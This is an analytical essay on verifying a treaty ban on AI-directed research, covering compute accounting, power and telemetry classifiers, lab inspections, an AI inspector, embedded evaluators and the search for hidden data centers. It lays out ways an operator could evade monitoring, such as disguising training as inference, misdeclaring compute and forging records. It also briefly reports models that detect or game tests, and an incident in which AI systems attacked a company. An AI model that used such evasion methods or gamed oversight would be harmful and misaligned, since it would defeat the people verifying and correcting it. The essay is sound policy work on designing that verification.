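Service to users means running finished models for customers. Engineers call running a finished model "inference", whoever it is for. Idle time covers repairs and waiting.

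A site with 100,000 H100-equivalents has 72 million H100-hours to account for in a 30-day month. If inspectors can account for 99% of them, the remaining 1% is 720,000 H100-hours, or 1,000 chips running all month. That is 36 times the 20,000 H100-hours that the specimen clause would let AI systems use between human decisions, so even an excellent audit could miss a clear breach.

An error of 1% would in fact be very good. According to Baker and colleagues, a working AI chip may do anything from under 1% to around 90% of the work it is theoretically capable of. Inspectors therefore need some way to convert declared work into hours, and one method they describe is

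> chip-hours accounted for = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per chip-hour × utilization)

where utilization is the share of its peak speed that the chip achieved. Suppose a laboratory declares a training run of 10^25 operations and reports 40% utilization. On H100s, which can do about 1,000 trillion operations a second, the run accounts for about 6.9 million chip-hours. If the engineers really reached 45%, it took only 6.2 million, and they have about 770,000 hours for something else. A lie of five percentage points, about a job that took less than a tenth of the site's month, has already hidden more than 1,000 chips.

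Inspectors can protect themselves by assuming that every job ran very efficiently, but an honest laboratory with inefficient software will then seem to be hiding something. Baker and colleagues suggest giving such a laboratory technical help to reach the assumed efficiency, and acknowledge that this would transfer technology to a rival.

Inspectors could also measure electricity, which doesn't depend on the operator's word. Every operation uses energy, so a meter on the power supply puts some ceiling on the work done. The ceiling is loose because the energy per operation depends on the format of the numbers, the numbers themselves and the chip's voltage, all of which the operator controls. An operator can run its declared work as cheaply as possible, let inspectors assume that it was expensive, and spend the difference on hidden work. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain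 Covert Compute?*, work out how much it could hide this way:

> most hidden operations = (declared operations × uncertainty in their energy cost + uncertainty in overhead energy) ÷ lowest energy cost of a hidden operation

The hidden work must also fit into the time the declared work leaves free. Kimpson and colleagues measured these quantities on Nvidia's A100, an older chip. In the worst case, a power meter could not rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the machine's declared capacity. The figure can exceed 100% because hidden work may use a simpler number format that the chip processes faster. This ceiling assumes that every condition favors the cheater at once, and perhaps no real schedule could reach it. But they also found a schedule that hides at least 41%. With the strictest additional checks, including re-running the declared work under the conditions inspectors had observed, the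 ceiling fell to 5.9%.

At the 100,000-chip site, 5.9% would be 5,900 H100-equivalents, nearly six times the error in the example. Combining the meter with other evidence might bring the figure down to 1%, though nobody has demonstrated this at a real site.

Even honest sites will be unable to account for some of their compute, so the parties would have to agree in advance how large this remainder may be before inspectors act. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors first ask for an explanation, then examine the doubtful machines or employees more closely, and then seek access that the agreement would not ordinarily give them, such as reading code themselves. In an extreme case, they could demand that the operator switch off some or all of its clusters during the investigation. This would be very expensive at a large site, and a party could misuse the power to slow down a rival.

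### What fits into the remainder

The importance of a 1% error depends on what the cheater wants to do with the hidden chips. At 40% utilization, 1,000 H100s perform about 10^24 operations in a month, which is the draft treaty's cap on a training run. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, put the frontier training runs of 2025 at 10 to 100 times that amount, so one would take the hidden chips ten months to eight years. With 5,900 chips, it would take seven weeks to a year and a half. Good accounting can therefore make secret frontier training at a declared site very slow, and even mediocre accounting slows it down.

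Research is much harder to bound because it can use so few chips. To measure how few, Barnett listed 36 innovations in pretraining (the long first stage of training a language model) that went into Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two openly released models whose developers had described their methods in detail. For each innovation, he added up the operations used to train all the models in the original paper and recorded the combined speed of the hardware. About half of the innovations would have been possible under a cap of 8 H100s. The paper that introduced the Transformer, the design behind most of today's language models, used one machine with eight chips whose combined speed was under a tenth of a single H100's.

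By that measure, the 1,000 chips in the remainder could support 125 such projects at once. To push the remainder below 8 chips, inspectors would have to account for all but 0.008% of the site's chip-hours. Random checks of the log could perhaps achieve this for false entries, because if 0.008% of entries were false, about 40,000 checks would have a 96% chance of finding at least one. No one has proposed a physical measurement that comes close to this accuracy for work the operator never logged. Baker and colleagues designed their methods for projects that use thousands of chips for several months, so an eight-chip project is far smaller than anything they claim to detect.

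The research probably used more computing than Barnett counted. Published papers rarely report the computing that went into failed experiments, and many of the innovations needed later tests at larger scale that the original papers do not include. Barnett also could not cover the private methods of closed laboratories or improvements to the later stages of training. However, the research did not necessarily need more, because scientists with plenty of chips have little reason to economize and could often have used fewer chips for longer.

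He also found that the hardware used for an innovation has been roughly doubling every year. If this continued, the median innovation in 2028 would use about 1,000 H100s, as many as the 1% error could hide. This growth may not make secret research easier for inspectors to detect, because the trend may only reflect how many chips researchers had, and a secret project would have a strong incentive to use fewer.

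There is better evidence that small projects run into trouble later, when they try to scale up their ideas. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* cites the engineers Jeff Dean and Noam Shazeer on how often ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones. It also cites Gundlach and colleagues, who found that several of the most important innovations bring different benefits at small and large scales. A secret team with eight chips might therefore produce a long list of promising ideas without knowing which ones would improve a frontier model. It would need larger experiments to find out, and those are easier to detect. It is still unclear how much a shortage of computing power would slow frontier research, and published estimates differ widely.

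Secret research is easier to detect through compute accounting when it is automated, because human researchers use chips only for their experiments, while AI researchers also need them to think. At one H100-equivalent each, the 10,000 copies that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang imagined would occupy a tenth of the example site, too much to fit into a remainder of 1% or even 5.9%. Accounting can therefore put a limit on the size of a hidden recursion at a declared site, but it can't rule out a small group of agents testing ideas on a few dozen chips. It also offers no protection if the operator declares the 10,000 agents as something else.

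### Research agents and customer service

Fully automated research would appear in the accounts as a great deal of inference, because the agents would spend much of their time reading, reasoning and writing code. There would also be many small training runs to test ideas and a few large ones to scale up those that worked. A laboratory where people direct the research uses compute in the same ways, and the proportions become more similar as AI takes over more of the work.

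An operator could hide the agents by counting their compute as service to users. The invented figures below show one month at the example site, in millions of H100-hours. In this example, 10,000 agents and their experiments occupy 10,000 H100-equivalents.

| | Declared | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 30.0 | 30.0 |
| Experiments | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| Service to users | 24.0 | 16.8 |
| Fully automated research | 0.0 | 7.2 |
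| Idle time | 5.3 | 5.3 |
| Unexplained remainder | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Total | 72.0 | 72.0 |

The account balances, and the remainder is the same 1% as at an honest site. The danger is therefore mostly in the declared entries, where a careful cheater can hide far more compute than in the remainder.

Inspectors could test the entry for service by recording all the traffic through a gateway. Answers to customers have to leave the building, whereas most of what research agents write can stay inside, so the record would show whether the service was large enough to justify the chips. Inspectors could also compare the declared service with payments and check that a sample of the customers exist. A company would find this evidence hard to fake, but a government could set up false customers and send them real traffic. AI Frontiers proposes monitoring how much computing a laboratory gives to its own internal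 inference, auditing the jobs that use the most computing, and limiting how long agents may work alone. Under these measures, an operator would at least have to explain any agents it admitted to running for itself.

Verification would be much simpler if chips behaved differently when their work was research. Researchers have made progress on workload classification, inferring from physical measurements what kind of job a chip is doing. Most of this work separates training from inference, because the two differ physically. In both, the chip runs the model forward, but in training it also works backward to find how each number in the model contributed to the error, and then updates the numbers.

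In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used nine standard readings that Nvidia chips report about themselves, such as power, temperature and memory use, to detect training. Across 1,404 runs on nine types of chip, their classifier identified training with 98.2% accuracy. On the hardest disguised jobs, which it had not seen before, accuracy was between 43% and 87%. It also wrongly flagged about 3% of other jobs as training. If that rate held at a site with 50,000 chips doing inference, it would flag about 1,500 of them by mistake, more than the 1,000 hidden chips in the example. Inspectors could reduce these errors by making the classifier less sensitive, but they would then miss more real training.

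These readings come from the operator's own chips, so an operator who could falsify them would defeat the method. In *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, Saleh K. (2026) looks for signals that inspectors could still use on an untrusted machine, such as delays that grow when other work competes for the chip. These delays can show that a chip is busy, but give little indication of why.

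Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200 so that they did not have to rely on the chip's own reports. They could tell training, inference and non-AI work apart with 97% accuracy. They then tried four ways of disguising training as inference, which slowed the training by 28% to 69%. Their improved classifier detected three of the disguises at least 99% of the time. It detected the hardest, which mixed small updates to the model with a lot of ordinary inference, only 48% to 88% of the time. Adding a rule to detect the brief dip in power during each update raised this to at least 98%. Inspectors would need to fit and guard many probes to use this method at a large site.

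A single meter for the whole building would be much more practical. In large training runs, thousands of chips alternate between calculating and exchanging results about once a second, so the site's power use rises and falls in a rhythm. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) developed a method that follows this rhythm even when it drifts. It detected at least 96% of undisguised runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. The best disguise they found escaped a full day's observation up to 13% of the time, but in small tests, training with it took about two to four times as much computing.

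These results come from simulated data centers and apply to a run that dominates the site. Kimpson and colleagues also simulated a site with a mix of jobs, but they kept several smaller training jobs in the background both with and without the dominant run. Their results therefore give no reason to think that a building's power meter could detect an eight-chip experiment.

None of these methods can distinguish a research agent from an agent serving a customer. Both run inference with the same model on the same chips, and both may be writing and testing code. The customer might also be using the model for AI research. The agents differ in their task and, for this agreement, in whether a person assigned it.

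### Controls on models, training and requests

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* describes several controls beyond measuring the chips, including restricting them to approved models. The paper favors listing permitted models over listing banned ones, because evaluators cannot reliably prove that a model is unable to do research. Developers could try to remove the ability by filtering the training data or training the model to refuse, but neither method is robust yet. The closest precedent is software meant to prevent people from copying films and games, which has a poor record.

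Lists of approved models are also a poor fit for a narrow agreement, because a list strict enough to stop automated research would probably exclude the best coding models, which the agreement is supposed to leave alone. Inspectors could still use a list to make sure that someone examines each new model before it goes into use.

Scher and Thiergart suggest connecting chips in groups of, for example, 128, with fast links inside each group and very slow links to everything else. The groups could serve text to customers but could not efficiently be used together for a large training run, which would help to enforce a cap on training. This would limit research agents much less, because they can work together by exchanging text and each group could run 16 eight-chip experiments at once.

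Reviewing training runs looks more useful. Operators would submit their code for runs on monitored clusters, perhaps only above a certain size, and a human or automated reviewer would look for new methods. A team that developed a method on a small secret cluster would then have to reveal it to use it on a large declared one. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* proposes this for an agreement that bans certain kinds of research outright. Under a ban on automated research alone, a new method would not be a breach, since people may lawfully invent one. Inspectors would have to ask which experiments led to the method and who chose them. If the log contained no such experiments, they would have good grounds for an investigation, although a capable team might fabricate a history of experiments.

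The paper also suggests reviewing training data, for instance to limit how much of it AI systems have written. Methods for proving which data an operator used are not ready, and a limit on AI-written data would also restrict a lot of research that people direct.

The most direct control is to monitor what running models are asked to do. Automated classifiers would screen every request, tool call and output for signs of AI research. Many AI companies already screen requests for other prohibited uses, and according to the paper, they could probably add AI research to the list fairly easily. Proving to foreign inspectors that the screening covers every running model would be much harder. Agents could also disguise their work, perhaps by breaking a research problem into ordinary programming tasks.

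Even perfect screening would flag much lawful work, because scientists would still be using AI for their research. Inspectors would learn where AI research was happening and how much computing it used, but they would still have to establish whether a person was directing it. That requires records of human decisions and interviews with the people who made them.

### What inspectors could use now

Governments could start using on-site counts, cameras and electricity meters immediately. Companies also have their own job logs and request classifiers, but they built these for internal use, not to convince a hostile government.

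Re-running declared work has reached the prototype stage. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, the hardware engineering firm Amodo describes its pilot, which combines DiFR with taps on the network cables of a rack of H200s. The startup Lucid Computing runs a test site with racks of H100 servers, where a government-funded team controls the tests, tries to defeat the checks and publishes its findings, including the failures. Workload classifiers are at a similar stage. Rahman and Tajdari have released theirs for others to attack, and Gargiulo and Kulp have tested theirs on one chip. These projects are the right kind of work, but they are far smaller than a site with 100,000 chips.

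The gateway is still only a design. Chips that block unapproved models are still a proposal, and so is inference monitoring that a rival government could trust to be complete. IFP has recommended that the US government and industry form a consortium to build shared hardware testbeds and a fully verifiable data center.

Scher and Thiergart warned in 2024 that the vast majority of the methods they surveyed needed years of development. Baker and colleagues expected in 2025 that a determined state could get around the technical methods until engineers had made substantial progress. The 2026 pilots began that work but do not yet overturn either judgment. Scher and Thiergart argue, however, that physical access can often make up for missing technology. If a government let foreign inspectors walk through its data centers, read the logs and question the staff, verification could begin before anyone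 had built a gateway.

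## Inspecting research inside declared laboratories

Two laboratories, one directed by a scientist and the other by an AI system, could run the same experiments on the same number of chips, and their chip records could match to the hour. To tell the laboratories apart, inspectors have to find out why each experiment followed the one before it.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside, so inspectors had to tell them apart. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that the missiles differed in their warheads, and that nuclear verification generally relies on physical measurements that trained experts can check independently. But no instrument measures human direction of research, so inspectors have to infer it from the laboratory's records and what its employees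 can explain.

### Evidence of human direction

An experiment log would list when each run started, which version of the code it used, which account launched it and what it produced. If each run starts four seconds after the last one ends, inspectors can tell from the timing alone that nobody has read the results in between. But a run that starts the next morning could follow from a human decision or from a timer.

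The code history, which records every change to a program with its author and date, may be better evidence. Inspectors could look for the program that controls the agents and check whether it waits for a person before starting another round of experiments. They would also need the written instructions that people gave the agents, since one sentence of plain English may be enough to keep a capable agent going on its own.

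A useful approval record would contain the options, the AI's recommendation, the person's choice and the reason for it. Inspectors could then check whether the choice made any difference. For example, if a director rejected the agents' plan, the code and experiments should change the next day.

Inspectors can use staffing records to calculate the most attention people could have given the work. If one scientist nominally directs 40 projects, an eight-hour day leaves 12 minutes for each. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to frontier AI research, so a laboratory would also struggle to invent qualified directors for its records.

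Interviews can show whether the people named in the records understood their own decisions. The Chemical Weapons Convention already gives inspectors the right to interview staff at a facility. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* suggests that a researcher's own government might oversee the interview, to protect her from misconduct by the inspectors. That oversight would also make her less likely to say anything her government would dislike.

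A laboratory could fake any of these records, and an AI system could write a month of plausible meeting notes in minutes. Faking them all consistently would be much harder, especially if the laboratory had to give inspectors a hash of its records every day. The laboratory would then have to forge the records while the work was going on, before it knew which project the inspectors would choose.

### One inspection from notice to verdict

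The inspection below is hypothetical. It applies the specimen clause, which requires a person to decide what to do next at least once every 20,000 H100-hours.

The laboratory gets 24 hours' notice. The notice names the site and the month under review, but not the project, and orders the laboratory to preserve its records. When the inspectors arrive, they compare the records with the daily hashes and draw a project at random from the job log, with the odds weighted toward larger projects. They draw a search for a better training method, in which agents and their experiments used 1,000 H100-equivalents for 30 days, or 720,000 H100-hours. The project therefore needed at least 36 human decisions, one every 20 hours.

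The inspectors first check that a named person wrote down the research question before the work began, and that someone approved any training run of a successor model in advance. They put the experiments and the recorded decisions on one timeline. They find 41 decisions, which is more than enough, but none between 6 p.m. one Friday and 8 a.m. the next Monday. In those 62 hours the agents used 62,000 H100-hours, over three times the limit.

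Next, the inspectors interview the project's two directors separately, without AI assistance, about ten decisions drawn at random. They ask what the alternatives were and what result would have changed the director's mind. One director says she looked at the results from home on the Saturday and saw no reason to intervene. The server's records show she had a summary open for four minutes. The laboratory then has two days to produce any further evidence.

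The inspectors could report that the laboratory complied, that it broke the agreement, or that they could not tell. Here they would report a breach of the time limit, because nobody recorded a decision that weekend. If the directors explained the ten decisions well, and the code changed accordingly after each one, the inspectors could also report that people directed the rest of the project. The laboratory can easily prevent another lapse by making the agents stop when they reach the limit. If the treaty recognized only one kind of breach, inspectors would be tempted to ignore this lapse, because reporting it could start an international crisis.

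A harder case would be a project that met every numerical limit but whose directors could not explain their choices. Under the specimen clause, the party must show that people direct the work, so unresolved doubt would count against the laboratory. This is harsh on a company with poor records, but giving it the benefit of the doubt would reward bad record-keeping.

### Twenty-eight mechanisms

In June 2026, Aaron Scher, the draft treaty's lead author, published the fullest list of ways to check research. His *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* catalogs 28 mechanisms in four groups. Eight, including whistleblowing and international search warrants, are meant for covert projects. Twelve apply to declared organizations and five to the use of declared chips. The last three are meant to stop the development or spread of models, algorithms and data that would help with forbidden research.

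Scher ranks the mechanisms within each group by an informal judgment of their costs and benefits. He has not tested them against one another, so the ranking is one specialist's opinion. He also had in mind a treaty that bans certain kinds of research regardless of who does it, so several of the mechanisms need changes before they can show who is in charge of the research.

Scher ranks AI-assisted code review first for declared organizations. The laboratory would submit all its research and production code, and perhaps its experiment logs and documents, and an AI system would flag possible violations. Programmers already use automated tools to find bugs and security holes. Scher's example of something the system might flag is a new training algorithm, but the narrower ban would allow that. The reviewer would instead have to look for code that lets agents choose and start experiments without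 waiting for anyone. The main weakness of code review is that outsiders cannot easily confirm that the laboratory submits everything every time.

The second option is resident auditors, who would work full-time inside the laboratory, watch the daily work and report to the verification body. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept resident inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. A resident could notice things that no log contains, such as a team whose members have stopped arguing about results. But residents would also learn trade secrets and much else that they don't need for a verdict. Scher thinks laboratories would more readily accept a duty to keep records and disclose some on request than accept residents, though this would give inspectors weaker evidence.

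Under advance registration, a laboratory would send its research plans to the verification body, which would clear them or object, perhaps automatically. Ethics boards review studies of human subjects similarly, and the US Food and Drug Administration reviews clinical trials, though both are slow. If forbidden work then took place, either the verification body had misjudged the plan or the laboratory had evaded registration, and evasion would itself be a flagrant violation. For a ban on automated research, registration would also record who chose the question and when. Its main weakness is that nobody can reliably predict where research will lead. A person could also sign a plan that an AI wrote, so inspectors would still need to interview the signer.

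Attestations would cost much less. Five or more employees from different divisions would periodically sign a statement that the organization is not doing or planning any forbidden research. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires American chief executives and finance chiefs to certify their companies' financial reports, with criminal penalties for false statements. Scher expects attestations to be ineffective against a highly competent adversary, and a government could presumably order five people to sign. They would work better in an ordinary company, where each signatory would have a personal reason to ask what the other divisions were doing, and inspectors could focus on the division of anyone who refused to sign.

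Testing models for unexplained capability gains ranks eleventh of the twelve. Outside evaluators would test a laboratory's models and report any improvement that its declared work could not explain. Scher cites no precedent from arms control, though outside organizations already test models for AI companies. Under his broad treaty, which restricts both computing and research, almost any large gain would be suspicious. The narrow ban would let people keep improving models, so inspectors would need to know how much improvement to expect from human-directed work, which nobody can calculate well. A laboratory could also game the tests, and some models can now detect when they are being tested.

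Tests of finished models also come late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the 2026 incident in which OpenAI's systems attacked the AI company Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo Research, which evaluates AI systems for dangerous behavior, wants outside evaluators to work within an AI company while it trains and uses its models. Inspectors looking for automated research have even more reason to be there early, since a finished model reveals little about whether people or AI chose the experiments behind it.

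The other mechanisms for declared organizations include software that monitors employees' work devices, secure workplaces without personal devices, and review of papers before publication. Scher warns that governments could misuse these powers for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. Two more mechanisms concern the design and manufacture of chips, which a ban on automated AI research might not cover.

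### Access and secrecy

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) suggests giving inspectors enough access to confirm that no unauthorized training run is under way, but not enough to see exactly what the computers are doing. That might be enough to verify a cap on training, but to judge who directs research, inspectors need to know what the research was and why someone chose it. A good interviewer would ask a scientist why an approach failed, and the answer could save a competitor months of work.

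A laboratory can search inspectors' bags and keep their phones, but it cannot make them forget a training method.

The history of nuclear arms control gives some grounds for optimism. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker 2023) studies three types of nuclear agreement and concludes that preparation could reduce the foreseeable problems of AI verification to a level that nuclear inspectors managed. Governments would have to develop secure ways to check hardware without exposing secrets, and start with an incomplete system whose gaps they could close quickly once they had the political will. But the paper mostly considers AI development that relies on thousands of specialized chips, so its conclusion supports compute accounting better than it supports inspections of scientists' reasons.

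### An AI inspector that reports only a verdict

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang raised the idea of an AI inspector that would keep a laboratory's secrets on site. Scher's code reviewer would similarly report only findings that bear on compliance. Nobody has fully specified such an inspector, but it might work roughly as follows.

The two governments would choose and examine a model, agree on its instructions, and record a hash of each. At the laboratory, a computer that both sides had secured would load the model and check the hashes. The laboratory would then supply its code, logs, approvals and internal messages. The model would build a timeline from these, like the one in the invented inspection, and check it against the agreement. Only one of four fixed messages would leave the computer: compliant, breach, records missing, or human review needed.

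Each government would first have to trust the model. It might suspect the other of having trained the model to overlook certain violations, and examining the model's internal workings could not yet convince every expert either way. Scher adds that the model must be competent, must not try to sabotage verification, and must resist text designed to manipulate it. The governments could test it on planted violations. A model that missed 5% of such violations would have less than a 5% chance of catching 60 in a row. But the governments would learn little from this test about how well the model catches kinds of violations that neither side had thought to plant.

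Each side could instead bring its own model, and people would review any case where the two models disagreed. A cheater would then have to fool both. But a government could build its model to raise false alarms so that its reviewers could read the other side's research. The agreement would need to limit how many human reviews each side could trigger.

An AI inspector is probably limited more by the records it receives than by its intelligence. It could read every document in the building overnight and still be unable to identify those the laboratory had left out. Inspectors could reduce this risk by comparing the documents with the job log and the daily hashes. If the log contained a large experiment that no code or discussion explained, the model should report missing records. It could not detect unrecorded conversations this way, so people would still have to conduct interviews.

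Finally, both sides would have to trust the computer. Inspectors would worry that the laboratory had altered it to print "compliant" whatever the model's output, and the laboratory would worry that it leaked secrets. Keeping the answers short would not prevent leaks, because 20 yes-or-no answers can distinguish more than a million possibilities. The parties would have to fix the questions in advance so that inspectors could not extract a secret one answer at a time. Baker and colleagues' secured cluster for re-running declared work raises much the same hardware problem, which engineers have not solved.

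An automated inspector that gave no reasons would be poorly suited to deciding whether a country had broken the agreement, even if it were trustworthy. The accused government would deny the charge, and other countries would have no way to decide who was right. A verdict serious enough to bring sanctions would therefore need evidence that people could read. The inspector would be more useful for selecting projects for human review. If it examined 1,000 projects and referred 20, people would see the secrets of 20 projects instead of 1,000.

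### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Two AI companies have recently let outsiders work inside them, which is the closest existing practice to having resident inspectors. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the six evaluators have company equipment, office space, and internal access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in categories set in advance, and it decides what falls into them. It has compared the evaluators to the examiners who work inside banks.

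METR had already tried to measure how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff spent 11 weeks on the work, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure near 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. They guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration.

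METR had a cooperative host and was estimating how much AI contributed, which is easier than determining who was in charge. The range of its estimate was still too wide for a treaty that capped the pace of progress. More data might not have narrowed the range much. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers on both sides were very unsure how to combine it.

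To avoid helping other AI developers, Anthropic redacted from public view most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a similar gap between the public and private versions of Anthropic's own August risk report. The public version put the speedup from AI at less than a factor of two. The private version, which METR read, gave a central estimate just below two and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

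OpenAI announced a more limited program in November 2026. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, the nonprofit laboratory Transluce, and Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models. OpenAI offers them source code, training data, intermediate versions of models and discussions with researchers, depending on what each assessment needs. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months at OpenAI. Transluce has six weeks, starting in early December.

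Under the terms described in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, OpenAI approves the individual assessors, decides on requests for more access and can ask for redactions. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings. Transluce calls its access "not comparable" to an employee's. But it can disclose which requests OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. A treaty should give inspectors the same right, because a refusal may be the most informative thing they can report.

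Several of the limits would especially weaken an inspection of who directs research. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objects that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not pre-approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently, as Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. An inspector would be most likely to learn from internal messages and unplanned conversations that the official directors no longer direct the research. OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen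 the relationships.

Even the more generous arrangement at Anthropic depends on the company's consent. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called embedded evaluators the key step in making promises to slow AI development verifiable. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that Anthropic can revoke METR's authority at will, and that METR has too few staff and too many social ties to AI companies to be independent. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that people speak of "verifying" and "auditing" when evaluators have no settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI. A narrow treaty would avoid some of this difficulty, because inspectors would only have to establish who made decisions, not judge how dangerous a model was.

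Inspection by a rival state would be much harder. Anthropic can show METR a secret and remove it from the published report, because METR does not build competing models. The company would have to withhold that secret from a rival government's inspectors, which would also deprive them of evidence. The host government would also fear that the inspectors were mapping its data centers for an attack.

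Choosing the inspectors would also be difficult. OpenAI screens assessors for security risks and conflicts of interest, which is reasonable for a company that invites them in. But a government with the same power could reject everyone who knew enough to detect its violations. However, the people best able to judge frontier research are mostly those who do it, and they may return to doing it for the other side. Banning inspectors from working for an AI developer for some years after an inspection would reduce this risk but make them hard to recruit.

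Inspectors employed by a joint body might be more acceptable, though anyone who holds several laboratories' secrets becomes a target for spies. METR (2026) reported two security incidents in the first half of the year. In one, attackers stole a key to public models, and in the other, attackers probed its systems but failed to reach internal data. METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive. An inspectorate with access to both American and Chinese laboratories should expect far more capable attackers.

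## Undeclared projects and responding in time

A government that wanted to cheat on a large scale would probably install chips and load a capable model onto them at a site it had not declared, away from foreign inspectors. Other governments would then have to find the site early enough to respond. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* calls secret data centers the most difficult challenge in checking limits on research, especially once AI models can do most of the work, because the cheater then needs little except chips.

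### Looking for buildings

Large data centers are hard to hide because they produce so much heat. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes how quickly hiding gets easier as sites get smaller. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or large chillers, which look odd on a building of only 2,000 square meters. A site with 1,000 can use the kind of cooling equipment that hospitals and supermarkets have, and one with 100 fits into a 12-meter container. One program for recognizing data centers in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts in its test sample and missed all four of the smaller ones.

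Electricity records have similar limits. A utility would notice a steady load of 10 megawatts, but a cryptocurrency mine or a paper mill can look much the same. A load of 0.1 megawatts would not stand out among millions of commercial customers. The government under suspicion might also control the records or generate the power itself. Scher and Thiergart estimate that 100,000 H100s would need about 130 megawatts, which is within the range of the reactors on some aircraft carriers.

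All this assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. If someone is, Koopmanschap and Barten think searchers could not rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds that a seabed site with 100,000 H100-equivalents is technically feasible, but only under demanding conditions. Such a site might be undetectable once it was running, though satellites would have a much better chance of spotting the cable-laying ships and fabrication yards needed to build it. Disguising a data center as an ordinary industrial building would be easier, since the equipment could arrive in normal deliveries. But the 10,000 figure comes from a single open study, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

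Detection unfortunately becomes unreliable at about 10,000 H100-equivalents. If each AI researcher and its experiments take up one H100-equivalent, as in the earlier examples, a site of that size could run all 10,000 copies that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang imagined. The site would be poorly suited to training their successor, because a frontier training run of 2025 would occupy all its chips for between one and ten months, leaving none for research.

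Negotiators have sometimes dealt with weak detection by banning less. Scher and colleagues note that the 1963 test ban treaty left out underground nuclear tests because they were difficult to detect. The same approach would not work well here, because exempting every site too small for satellites to find would allow an entire run of fully automated AI research.

### Tracing missing chips

Governments can also look for undeclared projects by tracing chips. Koopmanschap and Barten cite figures from Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect that searchers could trace much of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. This gives a rough but very high upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster.

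Smuggling makes chip sales records less reliable. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents reached China through 2025 in violation of American export controls. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's computing capacity. A hidden site with 10,000 H100-equivalents would need only 1.5% of that number. Most of the smuggled chips are presumably used for ordinary commercial work, and the Chinese government could declare them, but the United States would have no reliable sales records to compare with the declaration.

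Outsiders can detect some chip smuggling through procurement, trade and corporate records. C4ADS (2026), a Washington nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, used such records to identify at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips that Chinese universities and research institutions had bought for $1.7 million, and 50 diverted shipments worth about $13.4 million. At the same price per chip, the shipments would contain fewer than 500 chips. This kind of work is good at revealing smuggling routes, but it has documented only a tiny part of the trade.

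The AI Futures Project is more optimistic. In July 2026 it proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported. The United States and China would both audit the companies that make and sell chips, and use customer records to trace chips already in use. The project estimates that they could find 98.5% of existing chips, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. The remaining 1.5% of 20.2 million would still be about 300,000 chips. If each were as capable as an H100, they would fill 30 sites of the size that worries satellite analysts.

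Baker and colleagues suggest two further checks. Data centers contain many specialized components besides chips, so the suppliers of those components may know of sites missing from the chip records. Inspectors can also look for hidden rooms in declared data centers.

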